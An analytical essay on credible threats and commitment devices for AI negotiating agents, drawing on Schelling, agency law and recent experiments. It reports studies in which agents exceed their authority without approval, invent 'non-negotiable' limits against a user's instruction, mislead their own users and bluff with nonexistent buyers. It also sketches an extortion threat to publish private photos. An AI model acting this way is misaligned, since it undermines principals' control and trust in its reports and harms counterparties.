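# Legitimate uses of credible threats by AI agents acting for human principals

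## What a credible threat is and why a principal might want one

A threat is a statement that the speaker will do something unwelcome to the other side unless it complies. It is credible when the other side has reason to believe the speaker would carry it out. People often make threats through a representative, such as a lawyer who warns of a lawsuit or a union negotiator who warns of a strike. The representative is the agent, and the person or organisation they represent is the principal.

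The agent may now be an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes steps such as making offers or signing contracts on a principal's behalf. In an early trial, *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week classified market in its San Francisco office, where AI models struck every deal for the employees. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Art of the AI Deal’*, reports 186 deals among 69 people, worth about $4,000. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for staff in six offices. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts for businesses, and companies still have to work out how much authority to give them. That authority matters because, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, an authorised agent's offers and concessions directly determine the terms its principal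 gets.

Anthropic has also asked law firms how an agent should get the best deal for its user while respecting a fair outcome, according to a Financial Times report that Parekh summarises. One idea is for the user to sign a document verifying the agent's brief and rules. An agent with such a brief will eventually face a counterpart who won't compromise. It then matters what the agent is allowed to threaten and whether the counterpart will believe it.

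### The bicycle and the problem of belief

Suppose a man is selling a bicycle that is worth $60 to him and $100 to a buyer. She offers $70, and he says he will refuse. If she stands firm, accepting would leave him $10 better off than keeping the bicycle. A buyer who knows roughly what the bicycle is worth to him can work this out, so she doesn't believe him and doesn't raise her offer.

Now suppose he hands the sale to an AI agent with an instruction to refuse anything under $85. Neither he nor the agent can change the instruction, and the buyer can verify this. She must now pay $85 or go without the bicycle. At $85 she still gains $15, so she pays. The seller's gain rises from $10 to $25, and her gain falls by the same $15. The tactic can also fail. If the bicycle is worth only $80 to her, the agent turns her away, although any price between $60 and $80 would have suited them both.

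The seller has added a commitment, which is a step that removes the option of acting otherwise later or attaches a penalty to it. A threat backed by a commitment is a binding threat. Its maker will carry it out even if doing so then hurts him.

The economist Schelling (1956) gives the standard account of this logic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using the sale of a house as his example. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. Schelling also describes a human counterpart of the bicycle agent, a purchaser whose board of directors has authorised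 no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. In both cases the buyer gains by losing the freedom to offer more.

The other side also has to see the commitment. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes commitment mechanisms as ways of binding oneself that outsiders find credible. Her example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws out the steering wheel. If the bicycle buyer mistakes the $85 floor for an ordinary opening price, the seller gains little or nothing by giving up his flexibility, and may lose the sale.

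Many threats need no commitment. If the seller had an $80 offer from someone else, refusing $70 would be in his interest, and telling the buyer so would only inform her. Schelling puts the threat to fight if attacked in this class, along with the threat to cut one's price if a competitor does. Such a threat communicates the speaker's incentives, and both parties benefit when it deters. By contrast, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would have no reason to strike, either before or after the employer refuses. But it has a reason to commit itself in advance if it expects the threat to persuade the employer to give in, because it then won't have to strike.

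### Four uses

The bicycle seller's refusal is a case of walking away from a negotiation, as when a tenant says she will take the flat across the road unless the rent comes down. A penalty clause is a threat written into the agreement, such as a caterer owing the couple $500 if the wedding lunch arrives an hour late. People also use threats to enforce claims they already have, as when a former tenant says she will go to the small claims court unless her landlord returns the deposit by Friday. Threats can also deter attacks, as when a shop puts up a sign saying it prosecutes every shoplifter, even over a chocolate bar.

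In all of these cases, the threatener may regret having to follow through. Moving house is a nuisance, a day in court can cost more than the deposit, and a shop that prosecutes someone over a chocolate bar won't recover the expense. The other side can see this and may bet that the threatener won't follow through. A principal might therefore want an agent that won't reconsider when the time comes to carry out the threat.

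### When a threat is legitimate

Commitment works just as well for a blackmailer, so a threat's credibility does not determine whether it is acceptable. Philosophers have mostly approached that question by studying coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls the robber's proposal (your wallet or I'll shoot) a "demand/threat", a term that reflects its two parts. Since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, most work on coercion has focused on how the proposal changes the victim's situation compared with a baseline, typically her situation before the proposal. By that measure, the bicycle seller does nothing to the buyer by refusing, because she ends up where she was before she saw the advertisement. It still makes sense to count his refusal as a threat, because he has the same difficulty being believed, and to judge its legitimacy separately.

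A working test has four questions, and a legitimate threat needs a yes to each:

1. May the principal do the threatened act?
2. May the principal make the demand?
3. Did the principal authorise the threat?
4. Is the harm proportionate to what is at stake, and does it spare third parties?

The act and the demand need separate answers because either can be wrong without the other. A lender may demand repayment but may not break the borrower's windows to get it. A man may report his neighbour's illegal extension to the council, yet he may not ask the neighbour for $1,000 to keep quiet. (Where the law draws these lines varies with the place and the claim.)

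Authorisation deserves more attention with AI agents than it usually gets with human ones. Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) summarises agency law as allowing an agent to act only within its actual authority, and Liu's benchmark requires agents to ask before exceeding that authority. Permission to sell a bicycle does not obviously include permission to permanently refuse every offer below $85. The principal also may not have foreseen the agent's tactics. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which a negotiating strategy emerges while the agent is running, and the agent does business in ways its principals may not consider fair.

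Liu tested whether 17 open-weight models kept to their authority in simulated disputes and sales, such as those over refunds, bills and deposits. Agents could accept offers that met one threshold, had to ask a simulated principal about worse ones, and could never go beyond a second threshold. They also needed the principal's consent to share some documents. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. The models were small or mid-sized, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so the strongest current systems may do considerably better. Liu counted acceptances and disclosures rather than threats, but an agent that skips an approval before accepting an offer could also skip one before issuing a threat, and the principal could not correct an irrevocable threat.

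Calculating what will deter the other side doesn't keep a threat proportionate, so that limit has to come from elsewhere. Schelling argues that, for deterrence, a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works is never carried out. On this reasoning, threatening prison for overtime parking would be unnecessary but no more harmful than threatening a fine. But a threat can fail because the other side misunderstands it or has already made a commitment it can't reverse, and then someone suffers the full harm. It is safer to judge a threat on the assumption that the agent will have to carry it out, and to include harm to bystanders in that judgment. For example, an agent disputing a phone bill could threaten to jam the company's support line, but carrying out the threat would also keep every other waiting customer from getting help.

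A threat to take one's business elsewhere is easy to justify. Suppose a user's agent tells his internet provider that he will switch to a rival charging $40 a month unless the provider matches that price. The user's contract has run out, so he is free to leave, and anyone may ask for a lower price. He told the agent to make the threat and to switch if necessary. The provider stands to lose one customer, and nobody else is affected. A binding threat would be just as legitimate if the user had agreed to that as well, but it would be riskier for him because he would have to switch even if staying turned out to suit him better.

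Suppose a former flatmate owes the same user $200, and the agent threatens to publish her private photographs unless she pays. The demand may be fair, because the debt is real, but the user has no right to publish the photographs, so he cannot authorize the agent to do it. Publication would also cause lasting harm, far out of proportion to $200, to her and anyone else in the pictures.

Human institutions do little to help someone make a threat like that binding. Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. She expects AI systems, too, to commit more easily to cooperation than to extortion, because the target of a threat doesn't want to help verify it. But she makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats well. An AI agent with access to the user's accounts could set up such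 a device in moments, for example a scheduled post that publishes the photographs unless a payment arrives. This gives designers a reason to consider limiting what agents can do.

### What a designer could take away

There are three different things to limit: stating a threat, being bound by it, and carrying it out.

An agent that could not state threats would be an odd representative, because it could act for its principal but could not tell the other side beforehand what it would do. The tenant's agent could still file a claim for her deposit, but it could not warn the landlord first, so he would face a lawsuit when a letter might have been enough. The bicycle agent could still turn down $70, but it could not tell the buyer about the $85 floor, so the floor would give her no reason to offer more.

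Removing the agent's power to carry out threats would do more damage. The restriction is plainly right for the photographs, since no agent should be able to publish them for this purpose. But if it applied to every threat, the agent could never turn down an offer or file a claim, however much its user stood to gain. A buyer who knew that the agent could not refuse would offer as little as she liked.

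The power to be bound is the hard case. An agent without it can still say that it will refuse, and can refuse whenever that is the better choice for its user at the time. The tenant with a better flat across the road loses nothing when she threatens to leave, because she would leave anyway. But her agent can no longer convince the landlord that it will sue when suing costs more than the deposit, unless she has some other reason to follow through. The bicycle seller's agent would again accept $70. A design that prevents an AI agent from making any binding threat, whatever its purpose, can be called blanket incapacity.

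The restriction also benefits the user. Schelling observes that once a binding threat has failed, it no longer serves a purpose and both parties would like to undo it, but they may be unable to agree on how. A user whose agent cannot bind itself gives up some bargaining power, but never faces a pointless lawsuit or loses a sale because of an instruction that nobody can withdraw.

The central question is whether that exchange would leave users worse represented, which depends partly on whether the other side can commit itself. Schelling imagines a society where only some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs. When a member offers $16,000 for a house and adds the words, the offer is final. When the seller, who is not a member, asks for $19,000, everyone knows that he is only bargaining. An AI agent that could make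 no binding commitments would be in that seller's position whenever its counterpart could make them. If neither side could, the disadvantage would disappear, and so would the deadlocks that arise when both sides bind themselves to incompatible terms.

The rest depends on how often a user's legitimate threats need to be binding, and on whether a designer can remove binding threats without also removing binding promises. Leskelä notes that the ability to commit makes threats more effective but also stabilises agreements that benefit everyone. The caterer's $500 clause shows how hard threats and promises can be to separate, because it is both a promise to the couple that lunch will arrive on time and a threat to the caterer if it doesn't.

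## How an AI agent's commitment can be made binding and believed

The bicycle seller's $85 floor worked because nobody could change it and the buyer could verify that. But a seller can usually switch his agent off, and a buyer who reads "I can't go below $85" in a chat window can't tell whether the agent is bluffing. A working commitment therefore has to bind the principal and give the other side a way to check that it does. Some devices meet one of these requirements well and the other badly.

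### Instructions that the principal cannot change in time

Schelling pointed out in 1956 that sending a delegate to bargain is a commitment if the delegate's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. The instructions don't have to be permanent. If a messenger carries an offer that expires at noon, and his sender is too far away to reach him before then, the sender cannot give way.

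The platform that runs an AI agent could create the same effect. The seller sets the $85 floor on Friday, the listing closes on Sunday, and the platform accepts no changes until Monday. The buyer can check this if the platform confirms the lock to her. But the lock has to cover every way the seller could sell the bicycle, including phoning her to sell it himself or starting a second agent with a lower floor. If she has already locked her own agent at $75, the seller's lock prevents a sale.

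Delegating to an agent does much less to make a threat credible when the other side can't see the agent's instructions. Suppose a seller gains from any price above $60, but his agent says it must refuse anything below $85. The buyer makes one final offer without seeing the agent's instructions. Since a secret floor can't affect her offer, setting it at $85 could lose the seller a sale but couldn't get him a higher price. He does best to let the agent accept anything above $60. The buyer can work this out, so she has no reason to believe the agent would refuse an offer below $85.

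Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract between principal and agent cannot serve as a commitment when outsiders cannot observe it, if two conditions hold: everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions typically fail with human agents. For example, a firm may pay its salesman on commission to keep him working, and the commission may also change how he bargains. Rivals who know how firms usually pay salesmen can allow for that without seeing his contract. An AI agent needs no commission, so its principal does not have that reason to give it terms that differ from his own interests. Secret instructions to software are therefore probably close to the case in which Katz found no commitment.

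Even visible instructions achieve little if the principal can renegotiate them. Once the seller's agent has turned down $70, the seller and the buyer would both prefer a sale at $75 to no sale, so the buyer will suggest that price if she can reach the seller. If she expects to reach him, she has no reason to offer $85 in the first place.

### Credibility against control

A principal who can overrule his agent at any moment weakens its threats. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, because the threatened party can spot any loophole in advance.

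But a principal who can't overrule his agent has to live with its mistakes. The agent may misread its instructions, or a mechanic may find a crack in the bicycle's frame on Saturday, after which $40 would be a good price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "specification-execution gap": a principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it while running. A commitment to be tough has the same gap.

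Several measures can partly solve this problem. The seller can set the lock to expire after a few days. He can also write in exceptions, such as a mechanic's report of a fault, as long as they are objective enough that the buyer can't talk him into one. Or he could keep the power to withdraw the bicycle from sale but give up the power to lower the price. He threatened to withdraw it anyway, so keeping that power doesn't make his threat less credible. The same approach works for other threats to refuse something, but a threat to take action, such as suing, loses credibility if the principal can call it off, because that is exactly the retreat the other side is hoping for.

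*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how a principal's involvement changes an agent's bargaining. The experiment compared matched negotiations with and without a user. In one version, the agent worked alone with the user's preferences in its prompt. In the other, a simulated user briefed the agent, answered its questions and had to consent before a deal became final. The counterparty's agent always worked alone. The seven games included selling a bicycle, selling a used car and dividing $100. Eight models were each run 100 times per game in each version, for a total of 11,200 runs.

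Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when a user with a veto was present, although two of the seven games showed no significant gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Agents with a user made smaller concessions in six of the games and averaged 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 without one.

The improvement seems to come from what the user told the agent. It disappeared when the user answered everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user briefed the agent properly first and then gave stock answers, about half of the improvement returned.

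The agents with users also invented more commitments. Pan and colleagues found that the share of runs in which an agent presented a flexible preference to the counterparty as a hard limit rose from 2.92% to 17.35%. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to make up a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterparty that the figure was "non-negotiable". This tactic barely correlated with payout (0.08), which is about what one would expect of a claim that nobody can check.

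A veto is also less useful when the user holding it is misinformed. In 14.3% of runs with a user, the agent misled its own user or pressured them without grounds, most often by misreporting the negotiation. In one run, it urged its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Misconduct towards the counterparty rose from 2.6% to 5.5% and included threats to go to other buyers who did not exist.

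The experiment used simulated users, and real ones may behave differently. More importantly, the counterparty's agent saw only the public messages and could not verify whether the user was able to give way. The experiment therefore does not show how much a visible veto weakens a threat.

### Reputation across many dealings

A principal can also stake future business on keeping his word. In Schelling's example, a motorist settling a claim after an accident cannot threaten to sue as effectively as his insurance company can, because the company has to protect its reputation for when it settles later claims. Shopkeepers make the same argument when they say that if they did it for you, they'd have to do it for everyone.

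A man selling one bicycle has no reputation for holding firm on price, but he might be able to rely on the reputation of the company behind his agent. If that company has handled thousands of sales and never lowered a locked minimum price, it has a reason to refuse when he asks it to lower his. The buyer can check the company's record if it publishes both the minimum prices and the final prices. Without both, nobody could tell that the company had lowered a minimum, so doing so wouldn't damage its reputation.

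Reputation's first weakness as a commitment device is that most deals are private. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players, and that it can prolong bargaining inefficiently. An agent can also build up trust over time and then defect when the stakes are highest, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls last-mile betrayal.

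An AI agent can easily start again under another name. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller whose agent avoids excessive prices because the buyer will remember them. In the model, this restraint disappears if the seller cares only about today's profit or can reset its identity. Replacing an agent's underlying AI model raises a related doubt, because the agent's past record may belong to a system that no longer runs.

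Schelling suggests breaking a large threat into small ones, so that the threatener can show it is serious by responding to the first few transgressions. A buyer of machine parts might have its agent cut the next order by 2% for each late delivery, instead of threatening to drop the supplier. The supplier finds the small penalty easier to believe, and the penalty does less damage if the agent has misjudged a delivery. Dividing the threat is therefore one of the few measures that help with both credibility and control.

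### Money in escrow and self-executing code

Suppose the seller deposits $30 with an escrow company, which is a neutral holder of other people's money. The company will give the $30 to a charity if the bicycle sells for less than $85, and otherwise return it. At $84 the seller would gain $24 compared with keeping the bicycle but lose the $30, so he has good reason to refuse. The buyer can ask the escrow company to confirm the terms and the deposit. The seller also keeps some control, because in an emergency he can still sell cheaply if he accepts the loss. (Courts limit some forfeits of this kind, depending on their size and purpose.)

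The charity is the weak point because it receives nothing unless the bicycle sells for less than $85. The buyer can promise that no such sale will happen unless the charity waives its claim, so if she offers it $5 for the waiver, it does better to accept. Schelling notes the same flaw in his house buyer's bet, where the seller of the house can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Placing bets with many people would help, because getting releases from all of them would cost too much. So would using a third party whose business depends on never renegotiating. Neither remedy stops the seller from disguising the price by recording a sale at $85 and handing back $15 in cash, since the escrow company will see only the record.

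A smart contract is a program that holds money or digital property and pays it out under conditions fixed in advance, so no person has to hold it. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it. The buyer, or her agent, can read the contract's code and see how much it holds.

However, the program controls only what it holds, so it can forfeit the seller's $30 but cannot stop him from handing over the bicycle. It also depends on someone to report outside events, such as the sale price, and that person can lie or make mistakes. Some smart contracts give their owner a key for changing the code, which brings back the problem of revocable instructions, but without the key nobody can stop a faulty program.

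Code also applies a threat's conditions exactly as written. Schelling observes that a precise threat may have to depend on something visible and slightly arbitrary, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A program that fines a supplier unless a parcel is scanned by noon will fine the supplier whose parcel arrived at 11:50 with a label too smudged to scan. A human manager would have waived the fine, but the supplier could then have counted on leniency in other cases.

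### Inspecting the agent's program and records

Two software agents could in principle read each other's code before they bargain. *Conditional Recall* traces this idea, known as program equilibrium, to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. A program might contain the rule "cooperate if the other program contains this same rule, and otherwise refuse". Two programs with this rule could then rely on each other to cooperate. The method fails if a party can read only part of the code, or if the owner changes the code after it has been read.

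Leskelä doubts that the method suits AI systems built from large neural networks, because reading such a network reveals little about what it will do. She compares it to predicting a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Even an agent with perfectly readable code could have arranged something in its surroundings beforehand that the inspection would miss. She considers having a much more capable system vouch for the agents, but this could cost more than the extra deals are worth. She also considers having agents vouch for others they know well, but this idea is still only a sketch.

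A more modest approach is to inspect only the part of the agent that enforces the commitment. A few lines of ordinary code could check each deal before it is signed and reject any price below $85, whatever the language model writes. The buyer then needs to understand only those lines and have evidence that they are running. Attestation can supply this evidence by using cryptography or special hardware to prove that a particular program processed particular inputs.

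The value of attestation depends on what the other side doubts. In Xie's model, published in July 2026, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent separately estimate an item's value, and each follows a mandate that its principal cannot freely override afterwards. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of the value, and the buyer insists on 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and asks for $80. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90 and may pay no more than $72. The sale fails, although both principals chose the same rule.

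In general, the sale can go ahead only if

(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

where η is the share that the seller promises to leave, σ is the share that the buyer requires, and m_S and m_B are the two agents' estimates of the value.

Proof of the data behind the $100 estimate might make this sale possible. If it persuaded the buying agent that the item was worth $100, the buyer's limit would rise from $72 to $80. Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule would leave the limit at $72, though it helps when the buyer suspects the agent of charging more than its mandate allows. If the buyer required 30% while the seller offered 20%, they would disagree about the division itself, and neither proof would settle that.

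Verification can also make both principals less defensive. In Xie's numerical example, an item is worth either 1 or 3, with a 30% chance of the higher value. Without attestation, the seller lets its agent price freely, and the buyer protects itself by demanding at least 25% of the estimated value. With attestation, the seller commits its agent to the lower of two candidate prices, and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, so attestation is worth buying if it costs less than the difference. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, not from market data. In other cases in the model, attestation mainly helps the seller charge more, or sellers buy too little of it because part of the saving goes to the buyer.

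The bicycle buyer would need proof that the mandate sets an $85 floor and that the agent enforces it. She doesn't need to know what the bicycle is worth to the seller. A buyer in Xie's model wants to see evidence of restraint, but the bicycle buyer gains nothing from learning that the floor is real. Schelling notes that someone who cannot receive messages may deter a threat. A buyer could likewise instruct her agent to ignore all proofs of minimum prices. If sellers knew this, they would have less reason to set such prices.

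### When an agent's word binds its principal in law

The law can hold a principal to an agreement his agent made, even if he never saw it. In the United States the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute for the states. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says the Act applies to AI agents that buy and sell, including when they make errors.

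A principal can't escape a contract merely because software made it. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake excuses anyone. The Act gives people who deal with a program some extra protection. A person who types 1,000 instead of 100 can undo the order if the program offered no chance to correct the error, provided that she reports the error promptly and returns what she received without having benefited from it.

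What happens when an agent exceeds its instructions is less clear. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that a human agent's authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. A human agent who spends $150 with a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50 himself, which software can't do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes this actual authority from apparent authority, which depends on what a business led its customers to believe its chatbot could do. A customer who reasonably relied on that impression may have a claim even if the chatbot broke its secret instructions.

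Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law, rejects the comparison between AI agents and human agents. Mik (2026) reports with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer makes and a user deploys, not as a legal agent of either. On that view, a user would find it harder to blame the AI as a disobedient representative, because the law would not treat it as his representative.

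A business can be liable for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot makes no contract, as a Canadian case shows. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

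The tribunal awarded the passenger $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot's offer can form a contract.

Principals still try to disown what their agents say. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, describes a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. An email from the leasing office gave her until the end of November to pay, but days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord said its AI assistant had granted the extension by mistake, and she has gone to court. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer similarly withdrew an offer its chatbot had made. Such cases give people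 less reason to believe AI agents' promises and threats.

Contract law supports promises far more than threats. If the bicycle agent announces a floor of $85 and the seller then accepts $70, the buyer has no complaint and nobody else has a claim. Schelling explains the difference by who can release the speaker from the commitment. A promise is made to the other party, who wants it kept and can sue. Companies value what textbooks call the right to be sued because nobody would lend to a company that no one could take to court. The target of a threat would gladly release the speaker, so someone else has to hold the speaker to it.

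Apart from that, the same devices can back both threats and promises. The $30 in escrow backs a threat if it goes to a charity when the bicycle sells too cheaply, and a promise if it goes to the buyer when the bicycle arrives without the new tyres she was promised. A locked instruction can also guarantee either a refusal or a refund.

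## Walking away from a negotiation

A seller with a better bid elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave without any commitment, because leaving is in his interest. He needs a commitment when he wants to insist on more than his alternatives justify. The two refusals may look the same in a chat window, but if the buyer doesn't raise the offer, the first seller can take the better bid, while the second loses a deal that may have been better than his alternatives.

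A party's outside option is what it gets if it leaves without a deal. The seller's is to keep the bicycle, which is worth $60 to him. His reservation price, the worst price he could accept without being worse off than if he left, is therefore also $60. The buyer's reservation price is $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have $40 of gains to divide.

### What an outside option is worth

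The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this kind of haggling in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing a price until one accepts, and delay makes any deal worth a little less to both. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises his result: the model has only one outcome in which both parties act rationally at every step, and it is essentially the one John Nash derived from general principles in 1950.

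Suppose each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal to either party. Let x be the gain, out of the $40, that a party can secure when it is its turn to propose. Someone who refuses an offer can secure x in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to leave the other side 0.9x and keeps the rest:

x = 40 − 0.9x

This gives x = $21.05. If the seller goes first, he proposes $81.05 and the buyer accepts at once, because she would gain nothing by holding out. If she goes first, the price is $78.95. The advantage of going first shrinks as less value is lost to delay. When a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by only 1%, the two prices are $80.10 and $79.90, so equally patient parties who can answer each other quickly will settle at about $80.

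The less patient side gets a worse price. If the seller loses twice as much from delay as the buyer does, his share falls to about a third of the gains and the price to about $73. An AI agent doesn't get tired of haggling, but the price depends on the principal's patience, and a seller who is moving house on Saturday is still in a hurry.

The buyer who offered $70 and stood firm could make a final offer, which Rubinstein's model rules out. If she couldn't, the seller could credibly refuse $70, since he would expect about $80 from the next exchange. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the final offer matters when AI agents bargain. In its experiments, pairs of agents bargained over a single good, and both knew its cost to the seller and its value to the buyer. When only one side could make an offer, sellers run by GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the gains from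 trade if the offer was theirs and 0.4% if it was the buyer's. With six messages instead of two, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also came closer to an even split in longer exchanges, although Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 98.7%.

Suppose a rival bids $75 for the bicycle. The seller's reservation price rises to $75, since he would no longer sell to the original buyer for less, but the price stays at $80. Selling to the rival would leave him $15 better off than keeping the bicycle, while selling to the original buyer would leave him $20 better off, so the buyer can ignore a threat to leave. If the rival bids $90, that sale would leave him $30 better off, and the original buyer has to pay $90, but no more, to keep him.

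Under what economists call the outside option principle, an alternative changes the price only if it is better than what the party would get by continuing to bargain. For any rival bid up to $100, the price is $80 or the bid, whichever is higher. If the rival bids $105, the seller should take it. The principle also applies to the buyer. An equally good bicycle for $70 elsewhere lowers the price to $70, but one for $85 makes no difference.

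A rival's $75 bid only sets a minimum price, because the seller can't accept it without ending the negotiation. If the bicycle were instead worth $75 to him as something to ride, he could go on riding it during the negotiation, and the parties would split the difference between $75 and $100, at $87.50.

A second bid protects a seller against a buyer who has committed herself to a maximum price. If she has bound her agent to pay no more than $61 and the seller has no other bid, he does better to accept. If he has another bid of $75, he will leave, so a buyer who knows about it has to set her limit at $75 or higher to get the sale. Unlike a commitment of his own, a second bid can't make him miss a sale he would have wanted. An agent that can easily contact many buyers may therefore do more for its principal by looking for another bid than by sounding firm.

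### What a committed floor is worth

A committed floor is a minimum price that the agent must insist on, set above the lowest price the seller would actually accept. If a seller knew that his bicycle was worth $100 to the buyer, he could commit his agent to a floor of $99 and take almost all of the gains from the sale, provided that the buyer had not already committed her own agent to a price. Usually, though, he has to guess how much the bicycle is worth to her.

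Suppose he knows only that the bicycle is worth between $60 and $100 to her, with every value equally likely. His agent will sell at a floor of F dollars or not at all. The chance that she values the bicycle at F or more is (100 − F)/40, and a sale gains him F − 60. His expected gain is therefore

(F − 60) × (100 − F) / 40

His average gain is largest at a floor of $80, halfway between $60 and $100. He then gains $20 half the time, or $10 on average. The table compares three floors with an even split of the gains when both parties know her value.

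| Arrangement | Chance of a sale | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, value known | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Floor of $70 | 75% | $7.50 | $11.25 | $18.75 |
| Floor of $80 | 50% | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Floor of $90 | 25% | $7.50 | $1.25 | $8.75 |

The best floor earns the seller exactly what an even split would, but it prevents half of the trades and lowers the buyer's expected gain by $5. The seller doesn't get that $5. It is lost because buyers who value the bicycle at between $60 and $80 no longer buy it.

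He could try letting the agent bargain above a lower floor, but this doesn't help either. Take a floor of $70, with an even split whenever that gives a higher price. The agent now turns away buyers who value the bicycle at less than $70, who would have brought the seller $2.50 each on average. Buyers with values between $70 and $80 pay $70 instead of an average of $67.50, which brings in an extra $2.50 each. The two groups are the same size, so he still expects $10. (The exact balance depends on every value being equally likely. With other odds, the floor could do slightly better or worse.)

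An even split with full information is a high standard for comparison, because people who keep their values private miss some worthwhile trades even without a floor. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983, which says roughly that if both sides' values are private, no voluntary trading rule can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. So a floor may destroy less than $5 compared with ordinary haggling.

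The seller also has to be bound to the $80 floor. When a buyer refuses $80, the seller learns that she probably values the bicycle at less, and his best price for such a buyer is $70. A buyer who values it at $85 and expects him to lower the price will refuse $80 too, and wait. Without a binding commitment, he would sell at $80 less often than the calculation assumes.

A floor helps the seller when he would otherwise get less than half of the gains. Against a skilled buyer who would leave him a quarter of the gains, he could expect $5 from haggling and $10 from the $80 floor. A floor also helps when he knows roughly what the buyer will spend. If he knows that she values the bicycle at $90 or more, a $90 floor never loses the sale and gains him $30, compared with an average of $17.50 from an even split.

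A floor is also more attractive when the seller has another buyer. Suppose he knows as little about the second buyer's value as about the current buyer's, and so expects to gain $10 from her if the current buyer refuses. His best floor for the current buyer is then $85, and he expects to gain $15.63 in all. If he instead bargained for an even split and kept the second buyer as his outside option, he would expect to gain $12.50. But a seller with only one buyer should understand, before he authorises an $80 floor, that there is an even chance the bicycle will go unsold.

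Buyers can make the same calculation, and deals can fail when both sides demand too much. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously and could not revise it, so every price worked as a committed limit. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew the exact figures, and sellers run by every model set prices further above their costs. Claude Opus 5.5 traders realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's share dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by less than two percentage points. Knowing the other side's value makes a floor safer for one seller acting alone, but here everyone used that knowledge to ask for more.

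### Whether AI agents hold a limit

An agent has to refuse prices beyond its limit, whether that limit comes from a rival bid or a lock. Agents from a few years ago sometimes accepted them. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models negotiated over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The instructions forbade buyers' agents to exceed a budget and sellers' agents to sell below wholesale cost. Depending on the model, buyers' agents went over budget at rates of 0.36% to 11.76%, and sellers' agents sold below cost at rates of 0.31% to 7.91%. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen2.5-7B broke the limits most often.

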